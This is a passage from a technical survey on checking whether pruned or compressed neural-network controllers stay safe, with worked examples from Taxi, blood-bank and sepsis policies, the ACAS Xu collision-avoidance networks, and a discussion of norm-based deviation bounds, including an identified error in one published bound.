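In the Taxi experiments, the probability of finishing two jobs rose slightly when about 42% of the first layer was pruned. Gross and Spieker take this as a sign that pruning could improve safety. But they also report that the unpruned policy finishes two jobs with probability 1. If both figures refer to the same policy, lighter pruning had already lowered the probability, and the rise was a recovery from that loss.

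The robot on the bridge shows how this can happen. Suppose its policy computes

$$y = 0.1 + 0.2\,w - 0.25\,b$$

and goes slowly if $y$ is above 0. Here $w$ is 1 if the surface is wet and $b$ is 1 if the battery is low, and on the bridge both are 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.2 first and then the −0.25.

| Weights deleted | $y$ on the bridge | Speed | Probability of falling |
|---|---|---|---|
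| None | 0.05 | slow | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | −0.15 | fast | 0.10 |
| 0.2 and −0.25 | 0.10 | slow | 0.01 |

The low battery shifts the policy towards speed, and the wet surface counteracts that shift. Deleting the wet-surface weight leaves only the shift towards speed, and deleting the low-battery weight as well removes it. The requirement of at most 0.02 therefore holds, fails and then holds again as sparsity rises.

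There is weaker evidence of the same pattern in image classifiers. Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, pruned networks that recognise handwritten digits, retrained them, and counted the images for which a verifier could prove that a small change to the pixels wouldn't alter the answer. For one size of change, an average of 81.6 images out of 100 passed without pruning, 75.0 at 20% sparsity, 84.5 at 50% and 51.2 at 80%. Results varied widely among the ten networks at each level (standard deviations of 13 to 22 images), so the dip at 20% could be noise, but the drop at 80% is much clearer.

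A safe result at 60% sparsity therefore doesn't show that the same policy is safe at 40%. The 40% version is a different network and needs its own check, even though an engineer who has verified the 60% version might see it as the more cautious one to deploy.

Bisection fails for the same reason. Suppose a policy is safe at 0, 10, 20, 60 and 70% sparsity and unsafe at 30, 40, 50 and 80%. A bisection between 0 and 80% finds 40% unsafe, then 20% safe, then 30% unsafe. It returns 20% as the highest safe level and never tries 70%. The network it returns is safe, since Storm has checked it, but a sparser one may be safe too. A safe result at one level also doesn't mean that all lower levels are safe. To find the highest safe level on a list, one has to start at the top and work down until a network passes.

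### Prune, check and undo

Gross and Spieker suggest pruning further as long as the requirement holds, and treating the deleted connections as essential if it fails. One can turn this into a loop that makes no assumption about how safety changes with sparsity:

1. Write down every safety requirement with its probability bound, and check the original policy. If it fails any of them, stop.
2. Copy the current policy and set a batch of its weights to zero, for example the 1,000 smallest that aren't on the rejected list.
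3. Build the copy's Markov chain from the initial state and compute the probability for every requirement.
4. If all the bounds hold, make the copy the current policy and go back to step 2.
5. If any bound fails, discard the copy. Try again with half the batch, or, if the batch was a single weight, put that weight on the rejected list.
6. When all the remaining weights are on the list, clear it and go through them again. Stop when a complete pass removes nothing.

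The loop keeps only networks that Storm has checked in full, so it can stop at any time and return a policy that meets the requirements. It may still miss a sparser safe network. If two weights are safe to delete only together and never appear in the same batch, the loop keeps both. This would not happen in the bridge example, where the loop would reject deleting the 0.2, accept deleting the −0.25, and then accept deleting the 0.2 on a second try.

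Step 4 compares each probability with a fixed bound. Comparing it with the previous round's value would be risky, because ten rounds that each worsen it by 0.01 worsen it by 0.10 in total.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a similar loop for decision-tree policies. The loop starts with the least visited nodes, prunes them in batches, and retries rejected nodes before it stops. However, it decides whether to keep a change using a benchmark score rather than a safety requirement.

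One run in the weight-space programming experiments shows that such scores can be a poor guide to safety. Gross had large language models write and edit the weights of small policies, then checked the results with Storm. One taxi policy met the fuel requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. An edit raised that share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. Storm detected the failure, and one more edit restored the probability to 1. These were general weight edits rather than deletions, but the same applies to pruning, because a few wrong actions in states that the policy always passes through can ruin every run, while many in states it never reaches do no harm.

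Step 3 takes most of the loop's time. For the Taxi policy in the 2022 work, building the chain took just under five seconds on a laptop. At that speed, checking half a million weights one at a time would take about a month. Checking them in 500 batches of 1,000 would take about 40 minutes, plus the time to split and recheck any batches that fail.

### Using pruning to explain a policy

Since 2024, the same researchers have mostly used pruning to explain policies rather than compress them. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) ranked neurons by how strongly their activity correlates with that of other influential neurons, using only states relevant to a given requirement. For the requirement of finishing two taxi jobs, the passenger's destination and the number of finished jobs ranked highest. When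 they deleted the connections from these inputs, the probability of finishing two jobs fell to 0.25, as one would expect if the taxi guessed among four destinations. They name safe pruning as a future use of the ranking, which could help choose the batches in step 2.

The case study *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) shows why the loop has to check every requirement, not just the most important one. It analysed a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets keep for about five days, so the policy has to avoid both running out and overfilling the store. Over 200 steps, the original policy had a 2.9% probability of running out and a 1.1% probability of a full store. Removing the input for the freshest stock raised the probability of running out by 1,048%, to about one in three. A loop that checked only for shortages would have accepted removing the input for the oldest stock, which slightly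 lowered the probability of running out but raised the probability of a full store by 37%.

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), Gross examined a policy that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. In the model, patients treated under this policy survive with probability 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve. Feature pruning showed that the policy relied mainly on one of its 47 inputs, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the policy learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and that it might fail outside the model.

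These studies remove whole inputs. Gross has also proposed switching off single neurons and rechecking the network to find which neurons a particular requirement depends on. That would be closer to the pruning used to make a controller smaller.

### What the calculated probability depends on

Like a reachability proof, the method needs an accurate model of the system, and here the model must include every transition probability. The sepsis model groups patients into 716 clinical states and takes its probabilities from hospital records from 2001 to 2012. Another *COOL-MC* case study (2026), on bridge maintenance, uses artificial transition probabilities, and Gross warns readers to treat its absolute results with caution. The actions must also be discrete, so a controller that outputs a continuous force would need its output rounded to a fixed set of commands.

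The result also depends on the initial state, because COOL-MC builds the chain from a single state and the probability applies to runs from there. To cover different patients, the sepsis model starts in an artificial state that leads to a random patient, so the result is an average over patients. A pruned policy could keep the same average while becoming worse for a rare group.

If the network chooses an action that isn't available in the current state, COOL-MC replaces it with the first available action in alphabetical order. Pruning may make such choices more common. The verification result therefore applies to the network combined with this replacement rule, and a device that runs the network without the rule may behave differently.

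VERINTER supports only memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. To check a policy that remembers earlier observations, one has to add the relevant history to the state. This multiplies the number of states, which is already the main obstacle. On a 10-by-10 grid, the full model of Avoidance has about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The policy's chain had only 29 million transitions but almost as many states, because the obstacles move at random and the policy can't rule out many positions. Gross and colleagues needed 52 minutes to build the chain and about four more to check it, so testing twenty pruning levels would take over 18 hours. On a 12-by-12 grid, the check failed. Marzari and colleagues report that temporal-logic verification in general becomes intractable for systems with many variables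 or long horizons.

Finally, an unchanged probability doesn't mean that the pruned policy is safe. The Avoidance policy collided in about a third of its runs before pruning, so a pruned version that still scored 0.68 would be just as dangerous. The platelet policy has a 2.9% probability of running out, far above the roughly 3 in 10 billion that the best possible policy achieves in the same model.

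The requirement may also leave out the situation in which the policy fails. In the weight-space programming experiments, Gross took six taxi policies that all finished two jobs with probability 1 and checked them on three jobs without changing any weights. Four finished the third job with probability 1, and two with probability 0. Checking the two-job requirement couldn't reveal this difference because each run ended before it appeared. Pruning could likewise remove whatever a policy needs for the third job, and the measured probability of finishing two jobs would still be 1.

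## The aircraft collision avoidance table compressed into neural networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn left or right when another aircraft comes near. Its rules form a table too large for existing aircraft computers, so researchers trained small neural networks to imitate an early version of the table. Verifiers have since proved many open-loop properties of these networks, which concern the networks' outputs for given inputs rather than how a flight unfolds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole flights and found collisions, usually with less than a minute of computation.

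### From a score table to 45 networks

Once a second, the system chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table divides these quantities into 120 million states and holds a score for each advisory in each state.

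The designers computed the scores by dynamic programming. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process with penalties for near collisions and for disruptive alerts. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the formula for two simplified systems of the same kind:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} Tr(s,a)(s')\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

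$R$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ is a factor that gives later rewards less weight. A program starts with every score at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. In flight, the system issues the advisory with the highest score.

The table takes up over 2 GB, even after the designers thinned it out by a factor of 180. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) put the practical limit for older aircraft computers at about 120 MB. They trained a network of about 600,000 parameters that needs 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. The network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of the states.

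The best two advisories often have similar scores, so a small error in the network's scores can swap their order. A network trained with ordinary squared error reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily if they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, which increased agreement to 90–94%.

The single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Forty-five smaller networks replaced it, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only one runs at each step. In the version that verification researchers use, each network has six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters.

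### What the open-loop proofs cover

The standard test set has ten open-loop properties. One requires the system to order a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still includes 186 verification tasks based on these networks and properties. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses the networks to test a method that bounds the probability of an unsafe output. Other researchers use the networks to study whether a proof can be reused after the weights change.

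Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks". Each property concerns a single advisory, but an encounter can involve more than a hundred advisories, and each turn changes the state from which the system chooses the next one. A turn that looks reasonable by itself can therefore be part of a sequence that ends in a collision.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove that no such sequence exists. They assumed ideal conditions for the system, with perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A collision here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft have lost vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

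A forward search would have to follow every possible encounter, although most never come close to a collision. Bak and Tran started from the collisions and worked backwards:

1. Change the system so that it rounds the state to a grid before running a network. The weights stay as they are. All states in a grid cell now get the same advisory, so a single run of the network establishes what it does in the whole cell.
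2. Divide all possible collisions into small sets by position, speed, heading and last advisory. The coarsest grid, with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second (ft/s) and 1.5 degrees, gives 1,267,200 sets.
3. For each set, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. With a known turn rate the equations of motion are linear, so this calculation is exact.
4. Keep only those earlier states in which the system would really have ordered that turn. The choice of network depends on the advisory before that, so run the networks for all five possibilities on each grid cell.
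5. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, the system can't reach that set of collisions. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system isn't active yet, it has found an unsafe path.
6. Replay the path's starting state on the original system, without rounding. If the aircraft don't collide, make the grid finer and search again.

The end of one collision they found illustrates steps 3 to 5. The drone is in a strong right turn, 254 feet from the intruder. One second earlier, the distance was 1,299 feet and the previous advisory was a weak right turn. The network for that advisory outputs a strong right turn in that earlier state, so the step is possible and the search continues. Sixty more steps lead back to a distance of 61,462 feet.

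This method avoids the overestimates of a forward proof with boxes, and it works for any type of network because it only has to run the network. The number of grid cells limits the method, so it suits controllers with few inputs.

### Collisions under ideal conditions

Even the coarsest grid produced unsafe paths, and when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original system, it collided too. In one case, a drone flying at 140 ft/s meets an intruder flying at 1,113 ft/s. The system orders a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range and keeps the drone turning for 56 seconds, but the aircraft still end up 309 feet apart. The published starting state implies that they would have passed about 490 feet apart without any turn, so the system failed to prevent a collision that would have happened anyway. The drone flew almost 7,900 feet in that time, which should have been enough to get out of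 the way.

In another case, the system causes the collision. An intruder flying at 1,100 ft/s approaches from behind a drone flying at 114 ft/s. They would pass about 4,300 feet apart on their original courses, but the system orders a right turn that takes the drone back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of such systems, the number of near collisions with and without them, can hide cases like this, because a system that prevents many collisions and causes a few still scores well.

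Random simulation seldom finds these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for level flight and another 100 for aircraft whose vertical separation was shrinking. The level-flight batches averaged 17.07 unsafe runs each, or about one run in 88,000. The batches with shrinking separation averaged 0.07, or about one run in 21 million. The simulations drew starting states evenly from the whole operating range, so these rates are not real-world risks.

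The unsafe simulations in level flight mostly involved slow drones (133 ft/s on average) and fast intruders (998 ft/s on average), though one sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses this. In 150 million level-flight simulations, no intruder slower than 927 ft/s caused a collision, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 ft/s. Someone who had only the simulations might have concluded that slow intruders were harmless.

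### A proof for fast drones

Because many of the failures involved slow drones, Bak and Tran tried again with the drone's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. They proved the rounded system safe on a grid with steps of 250 feet and 50 ft/s. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a large server.

The result didn't extend far. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the original system allowed a collision, with the drone at 964 ft/s and the intruder at 1,198 ft/s. The system kept the drone turning right for over a minute, and the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation, just under the 500 feet that defines a collision. If the drone had flown straight, they would have been about 56,000 feet apart at that moment.

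The proof covers only the rounded system, so a real drone would have to round its inputs in the same way. Bak and Tran suggest that this could be attractive for certification, although it would usually make performance slightly worse. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly towards each other at 1,200 ft/s each, they get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Ruling this out would require a continuous-time analysis, which Bak and Tran consider possible. The collisions they found are still valid, because the aircraft are too close at the moment of the check.

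### Whether the compression is to blame

Bak and Tran showed that the compressed system is unsafe. They didn't run the same encounters with the original table, so the table may have had the same failures.

The best evidence on the table's own safety comes from Julian and colleagues, who ran both versions through the same 10 million simulated encounters:

| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters |
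|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1.846 |
| 45 networks, after removing a jump in the training scores | 1.564 |
| 45 networks, final training method | 1.451 |

The first attempt at compression raised the rate of near collisions by 25%, but better training removed the increase. The final networks had about 20 fewer near collisions than the table in 10 million encounters, a difference that could be due to chance. In some encounters, only the networks avoided a near collision, for example by alerting seven seconds earlier.

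So the table led to near collisions too. But these simulations included sensor noise, which could explain the table's failures, so they don't show that it also fails under Bak and Tran's ideal conditions. The simulated networks also had 45 neurons per layer, compared with 50 in Bak and Tran's.

There is also reason to expect failures in the table itself, because it is computed by trading off the risk of a collision against a penalty for alerts. The result may leave a small risk of collision in order to avoid many alerts, whereas a closed-loop proof must rule out every collision. Julian and Kochenderfer had this problem with HorizontalCAS, a simplified system modelled on ACAS Xu. Their proof failed when they allowed the aircraft's turn rates to vary slightly. It succeeded after they lowered the penalty for alerts, computed a new table and trained new networks on it.

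For one of Bak and Tran's collisions, though, compression is a likely cause. After more than two minutes of flight, the system switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles mean that the intruder is directly behind the drone, so a consistent table would score them alike. But a network receives them as opposite extremes of its input and may score them differently. Bak and Tran think this jump probably led to the collision.

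Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, suspect that the same jump explains many errors in networks for HorizontalCAS. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which don't jump. Their main proposal removes all compression errors, at least on the table's grid. They run the trained networks on every entry of the table and store the correct advisory wherever a network gets it wrong. In flight, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point, looks for a stored correction, and uses the network if there is none.

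For HorizontalCAS, the networks were right on 99.65% of the entries, and the whole system took up 4.76 MiB. For VerticalCAS, which is similar but tells pilots to climb or descend, the whole system took up 223 MiB, and nearly all of that was corrections. Christensen and colleagues expect a version for the full ACAS X systems to be considerably larger.

This guarantees agreement with the table, but not safety, since the system also reproduces any mistakes in the table. It would be a good tool for finding what causes collisions. Any collision that disappears when the corrections are switched on must come from the compression, and any that remains must come from the table or the rounding.

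### Other closed-loop proofs

Other analyses have proved safety, but under narrower conditions. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) searched forwards from encounters that begin 8,000 feet apart in level flight, with the drone at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. The search took about 12 days of computing and proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. The other 9.7% are undecided, because a forward search overestimates which states the system can reach, so the collisions it finds may not be real.

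Julian and Kochenderfer proved HorizontalCAS safe for unlimited time at one fixed pair of speeds. For VerticalCAS, the proof held when accelerations differed from the expected values by up to 5 ft/s², but failed at 6. It also failed when pilots could take up to three seconds to react. The network would repeatedly order a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier order to climb, then reverse its advice. A rule against reversing more than once restored the proof without changing the weights.

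In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Katz, Julian and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with an upper bound on the probability of a collision. They divide the continuous states into cells and use a verifier to find every advisory the network might give in each cell. They then assume the worst of those advisories and calculate the probability much as a model checker does. This method suits systems with random motion, where a forward search would reject a controller because of an extremely unlikely collision.

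### Open-loop properties that do guarantee safety

The ten standard properties came from intuition about sensible advice, and nobody had shown that together they rule out collisions. Open-loop properties can provide such a guarantee if they are derived from a closed-loop proof, as in the vancomycin example. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this approach into a general method.

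They start with a control envelope, a rule that says which actions are permitted in each state, together with a proof that any controller that follows it is safe forever. For a car following another, the envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations only under certain conditions on the distance and relative speed. The proof also provides an inductive invariant (a set the system never leaves). The property to verify is then

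$$\text{for all } s:\quad \mathrm{Inv}(s) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Permitted}(s, f(s)),$$

where $f$ is the network. This is an ordinary open-loop property, but if it holds, the closed loop is safe for unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues proved it for vertical collision avoidance networks in some scenarios. In others it failed, and they mapped the regions that contain counterexamples.

This kind of property is more useful to someone who wants to prune a controller, because pruning doesn't invalidate the envelope's proof. A pruned network could pass a recheck of all ten standard properties and still steer the drone into an intruder.

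### How this differs from pruning

Researchers trained the ACAS Xu networks from scratch to imitate a table, whereas a pruned network is made from one that is already trained. Nobody had proved the table safe, so compressing it could not invalidate a safety proof. Comparing the networks with the table is also easier than comparing a pruned network with its original, because a program can check each of the table's finitely many entries, while a pruned network and its original both accept a continuous range of inputs.

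Julian and colleagues tried pruning their large network to speed it up. They removed the smallest 2% of the weights at a time and retrained after each round. At 40% sparsity, the advisories had changed only slightly. At 60%, the share of wrong advisories had doubled, and at 80% the policy was drastically different. They describe the changes as "sporadic and global". Because the changes were scattered all over the state space, checking only a few critical regions could easily miss some.

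They gave up on pruning because of speed, not safety. Removing 60% of the weights would not have come close to offsetting the fiftyfold slowdown, whereas the 45 small networks ran slightly faster than the table. They reported no collision rates for the pruned networks. Bak and Tran's search could test pruned networks as it is, because it only needs to run them.

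## How far a pruned controller's output can move

Under the margin rule, a safety proof carries over to a pruned network if pruning moves the output by less than the margin. Applying the rule requires a proved limit on that movement. The method that takes the least computation is a formula that uses only the sizes of the weight matrices, the biases and the input. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (Shamrai, 2025) derives such a formula for a controller with one pruned layer and then extends it to several.

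### A bound from the sizes of the matrices

The formula uses the spectral norm $\|W\|$ of a matrix $W$, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A matrix that doubles one component and halves the other has a spectral norm of 2. The ordinary length of a vector $x$ is written $\|x\|$. The ReLU never lengthens a vector or moves two vectors further apart.

Suppose pruning changes the matrix of layer $k$ from $W_k$ to $W_k + \delta W_k$ and leaves the other layers alone. Follow a state $s$ through both networks:

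1. Before layer $k$ the networks are identical, so layer $k$ receives the same vector in both. Each earlier layer can lengthen the vector by at most its spectral norm, and then adds its bias. The length of the vector that reaches layer $k$ is therefore at most
$$\|s\| \prod_{\ell<k}\|W_\ell\| + \sum_{i<k} \|b_i\| \prod_{i<\ell<k}\|W_\ell\|.$$
2. In layer $k$, the two networks multiply this vector by different matrices. The results differ by at most $\|\delta W_k\|$ times its length.
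3. Each later layer can lengthen the difference by at most its spectral norm. The later biases cancel, because both networks add the same ones.

Multiplying the three factors gives Shamrai's bound on the difference between the original output $f(s)$ and the pruned output $g(s)$:

$$\|f(s) - g(s)\| \le C_k \|\delta W_k\|, \qquad C_k = \prod_{\ell>k}\|W_\ell\| \Big( \|s\| \prod_{\ell<k}\|W_\ell\| + \sum_{i<k} \|b_i\| \prod_{i<\ell<k}\|W_\ell\| \Big).$$

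To cover a whole region, one inserts the length of the longest state in it.

Despite the title, the derivation does not depend on second-order pruning, so the bound holds for any change to $W_k$, including magnitude pruning and rounding. The bound is also less new than Shamrai suggests. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) had already used spectral norms to bound how far a change in the weights moves a ReLU network's output, to study how well networks do on unseen data.

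Shamrai also lists GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, among the functions the bound covers. But GELU's slope reaches about 1.13, so it can increase the distance between two inputs, and the bound needs an extra factor of 1.13 for each GELU from layer $k$ onwards. The paper has no experiments, so one has to try the bound on an example to see how tight it is.

### The bound on the braking policy

In the braking policy, the first layer's matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and its biases form a vector of length 1. The longest state in the region has $d = 0.2$ and $v = 1$, and its length is 1.02. Deleting the output weight of 0.1 therefore moves the output by at most

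$$0.1 \times (1.02 \times 1 + 1) = 0.202.$$

The true deviation is 0.1 and the margin is 0.03. The bound is about twice the true value, which makes no difference here because both exceed the margin. For the other weights the results are less even:

| Weight deleted | Bound | True deviation | Property afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in the output layer | 0.202 | 0.1 | fails |
| −1 on the distance | 1.02 | 0.02 | holds |
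| 1 on the speed, first layer | 1.02 | 1 | holds |
| 1 on the speed, output layer | 2.02 | 1 | holds |

Deleting the −1 on the distance changes the middle term from $0.1(1-d)$ to 0.1, a difference of $0.1d$. This is at most 0.02 in the region, so the margin rule guarantees that the property survives. The bound is about fifty times too high to show this. It multiplies the change by the norm of the whole output layer, about 1, although the affected neuron reaches the output only through the weight of 0.1. It also uses the length of the whole state, which comes almost entirely from the speed, although the deleted weight multiplied only the distance.

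The bound is also too loose to show that rounding 0.1 to 0.08 is harmless. It gives a deviation of 0.040, which is twice the true value and just over the margin. Under this bound, the weight can shrink only to about 0.085. With the true deviation, the margin rule allows the weight to shrink to 0.07, and the property itself holds down to 0.0625.

### Why the bound loosens with depth

Multiplying the layers' spectral norms treats every layer as if it received the input it amplifies most. Take a layer that doubles the first component of a vector and halves the second, followed by a layer that does the reverse. Together they leave any vector with non-negative components unchanged, but the product of their norms is 4. For five such pairs in a row, the product is 1,024, while the true amplification factor is still 1.

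Ordinary networks have the same problem. A common way to choose a ReLU network's starting weights keeps a typical signal about the same length from layer to layer. But a large square layer with such weights has a spectral norm of about 2.8, which means that it stretches signals in some direction by that factor. Five of these layers multiply the bound by about 180. Training changes the weights, so this is only a rough guide, but a bound of this kind will seldom be useful for a controller with more than a few layers unless it was trained to have small norms.

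Even a short round of retraining after pruning can make $\delta W_k$ much larger, because the matrix contains every change to the layer, not just the deletions. Optimal Brain Surgeon can have the same effect because it also adjusts the surviving weights.

### An error in the bound for several layers

Engineers usually prune more than one layer, so Shamrai adds up the single-layer bounds to get $\sum_k C_k \|\delta W_k\|$, and states that the constants $C_k$ can be calculated using only the norms of the unpruned matrices. An engineer could then compute the constants before deciding what to delete.

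The proof prunes one layer at a time, starting with the earliest, and applies the single-layer bound to each change. By the third pruned layer, the incoming vector has already passed through two pruned matrices, so its length depends on their norms rather than those of the original matrices.

This wouldn't matter if pruning always lowered the norm, but it doesn't:

$$\left\| \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \right\| \approx 1.414, \qquad \left\| \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \right\| \approx 1.618.$$

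In the first matrix, the −1 makes the second row partly cancel a vector that the first row lengthens. Deleting it removes the cancellation.

The stated bound can then be false. One counterexample is a network of 24 layers that all use the first matrix, with no biases, pruned by deleting the −1 in each layer. For the input (1, 0), the original network outputs (4096, 0). The pruned network produces Fibonacci numbers and outputs (75025, 46368). These outputs are about 84,700 apart, but the bound is only about 69,500. The network is not a realistic controller, but it shows that the result is wrong as well as the proof.

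Using the larger of each layer's norms before and after pruning makes every step of the proof hold again. In the 24-layer example, this raises the bound to about 1.5 million, which is valid but of little use. For a three-layer controller with small changes, the correction would be slight.

The repaired constants depend on which weights one deletes, so one can no longer compute them in advance. One can instead replace every weight with its absolute value and use the spectral norm of the resulting matrix. This norm is at least as large as that of any matrix obtained by deleting weights from the original, because nonnegative entries can't cancel each other, so deleting them can't increase the norm. For the 2-by-2 matrix above, this bound is 2. The bound may not hold after retraining, which can make weights larger.

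### From one action to a whole run

Shamrai notes that the bounds "apply to the instantaneous control signal" and leaves whole trajectories to future work. That is a serious limit for a controller, because small errors in its actions can grow over a run.

A standard argument shows how the differences add up. Write the system's dynamics as $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$, and run the original and the pruned controller from the same starting state. Let $e(t)$ be the distance between the two states after $t$ steps, and let $D$ be a proved bound on the output deviation. Two things separate the states in the next step. The pruned controller's action differs by up to $D$ from what the original would do in the same state. And the two systems are already $e(t)$ apart, a gap that the original controller might widen or narrow. So

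$$e(t+1) \le r\,e(t) + L D.$$

$L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the action, meaning the largest factor by which a difference in the action can change the next state. $r$ is the Lipschitz constant of the original closed loop, the largest factor by which the distance between two states can grow in one step if the original controller acts in both. Since $e(0) = 0$, adding up the steps gives, for $r \ne 1$,

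$$e(t) \le L D\, \frac{r^t - 1}{r - 1}.$$

The bound depends mostly on $r$. When $LD$ is 0.005, the bound after 50 steps is 0.25 if $r$ is 1, but about 5.8 if $r$ is 1.1, which is more than a thousand times the error of a single step. If $r$ is 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.05, however long the run lasts, because the original controller's corrections shrink old errors as fast as pruning adds new ones.

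$r$ describes only the original system, so one can establish it once and reuse it for every pruned version. But $D$ must hold wherever the pruned system goes, including states the original never visits. The region for $D$ must therefore extend beyond the original's trajectories by at least the bound on $e(t)$.

The argument fails for controllers that choose among a few actions by comparing scores, such as the cart-pole policies or ACAS Xu. On the border between "left" and "right", an arbitrarily small change in the state reverses the push, so the closed loop has no finite $r$. A verifier can still handle such a controller by following both actions wherever pruning might swap them, though this makes the reachable sets larger.

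*Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers* (Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, 2024) proves a similar bound for linear systems, $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t$. It requires that the two controllers' outputs differ by at most $K\delta + \varepsilon$ for any two inputs that are $\delta$ apart, and obtains the same kind of sum with the growth factor $\|A\| + K\|B\|$ in place of $r$. This factor is easy to compute but overestimates how fast the states diverge. A good controller pushes diverging states back together, but adding the norms treats its influence as always driving them apart.

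They tested this on a simulated rocket landing with $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$. For the rocket's ordinary dynamics, the factor is 1.101 and the bound after 10 steps is 3.20. For a more strongly damped version, the factor is 0.901 and the bound is 1.31. The simulated differences were smaller than the bound in every case. After 100 steps, the first bound grows to about 30,000, which is meaningless for a rocket that starts 60 units above the ground, while the second stays close to 2. No choice of $K$ can bring the first system's factor below 1, since $\|A\|$ alone is 1.001.

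Finding an $r$ below 1 may require a different measure of distance. If two carts differ only in speed, their positions drift apart at first, even if the controller eventually brings them together, so the ordinary distance can grow even in a stable system. Weighting position and speed suitably can remove this effect. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a controller and such a measure together, with a formal guarantee that distances shrink. Such a controller would be a good candidate for pruning.

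### Computing the deviation with a verifier

A verifier can compute the deviation far more accurately than a product of norms can. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Shao (2023) combine the original and reduced networks into a single network that feeds both the same input and subtracts one output from the other in a final layer. A reachability tool then computes the largest value this difference can take over a region of inputs. They call this maximum the model reduction precision, $\rho$. For the braking policy without its −1, an exact tool would return 0.02, whereas the formula gives 1.02.

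The tool uses the deviation $\rho$ to verify the original controller with less computation. At every step of the closed-loop analysis, it computes the range of possible outputs of the small network and widens that range by $\rho$. The widened range contains every output of the original controller, so if the system is safe with the widened range, it is safe with the original.

Their test case is an adaptive cruise control system, in which a car keeps its distance from the car in front. The original network had five layers of 20 neurons, and the reduced one had two layers of 5. The deviation in commanded acceleration was 1.0234. They analysed the three seconds (300 control steps) after the front car starts to brake. The analysis time fell from 12.355 to 1.099 seconds.

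A deviation of about 1 is large, half the size of the front car's braking command of 2. The reduction still worked because the cars start at least 83 metres apart, well above the required distance of about 52. A constant acceleration error of 1.02 for three seconds shifts the modelled car's position by only about 3.3 metres. In tighter traffic or over a longer period, the small network might have been too inaccurate.

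They also widen the range by too little, adding only $\rho/2$ on each side when, by their own definition, the outputs can differ by the full $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 1.02, the small network could output 0 and the original 1.02, and a range of ±0.51 would miss the original's output. In their plots, the range computed from the small network does enclose the original's, so the mistake may not have affected this case, but a proof has to use the full $\rho$.

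The same calculation also works in the other direction, which is what someone deploying the pruned network needs. If the closed-loop proof for the original network still holds when its output is off by up to $\rho$, it covers the pruned network too. Habeeb and colleagues describe a version for finished proofs. If, for a given number of steps, the original's reachable states stay at least $\alpha$ away from the unsafe ones and the bound on $e(t)$ stays below $\alpha$, the system with the new controller is also safe over those steps.

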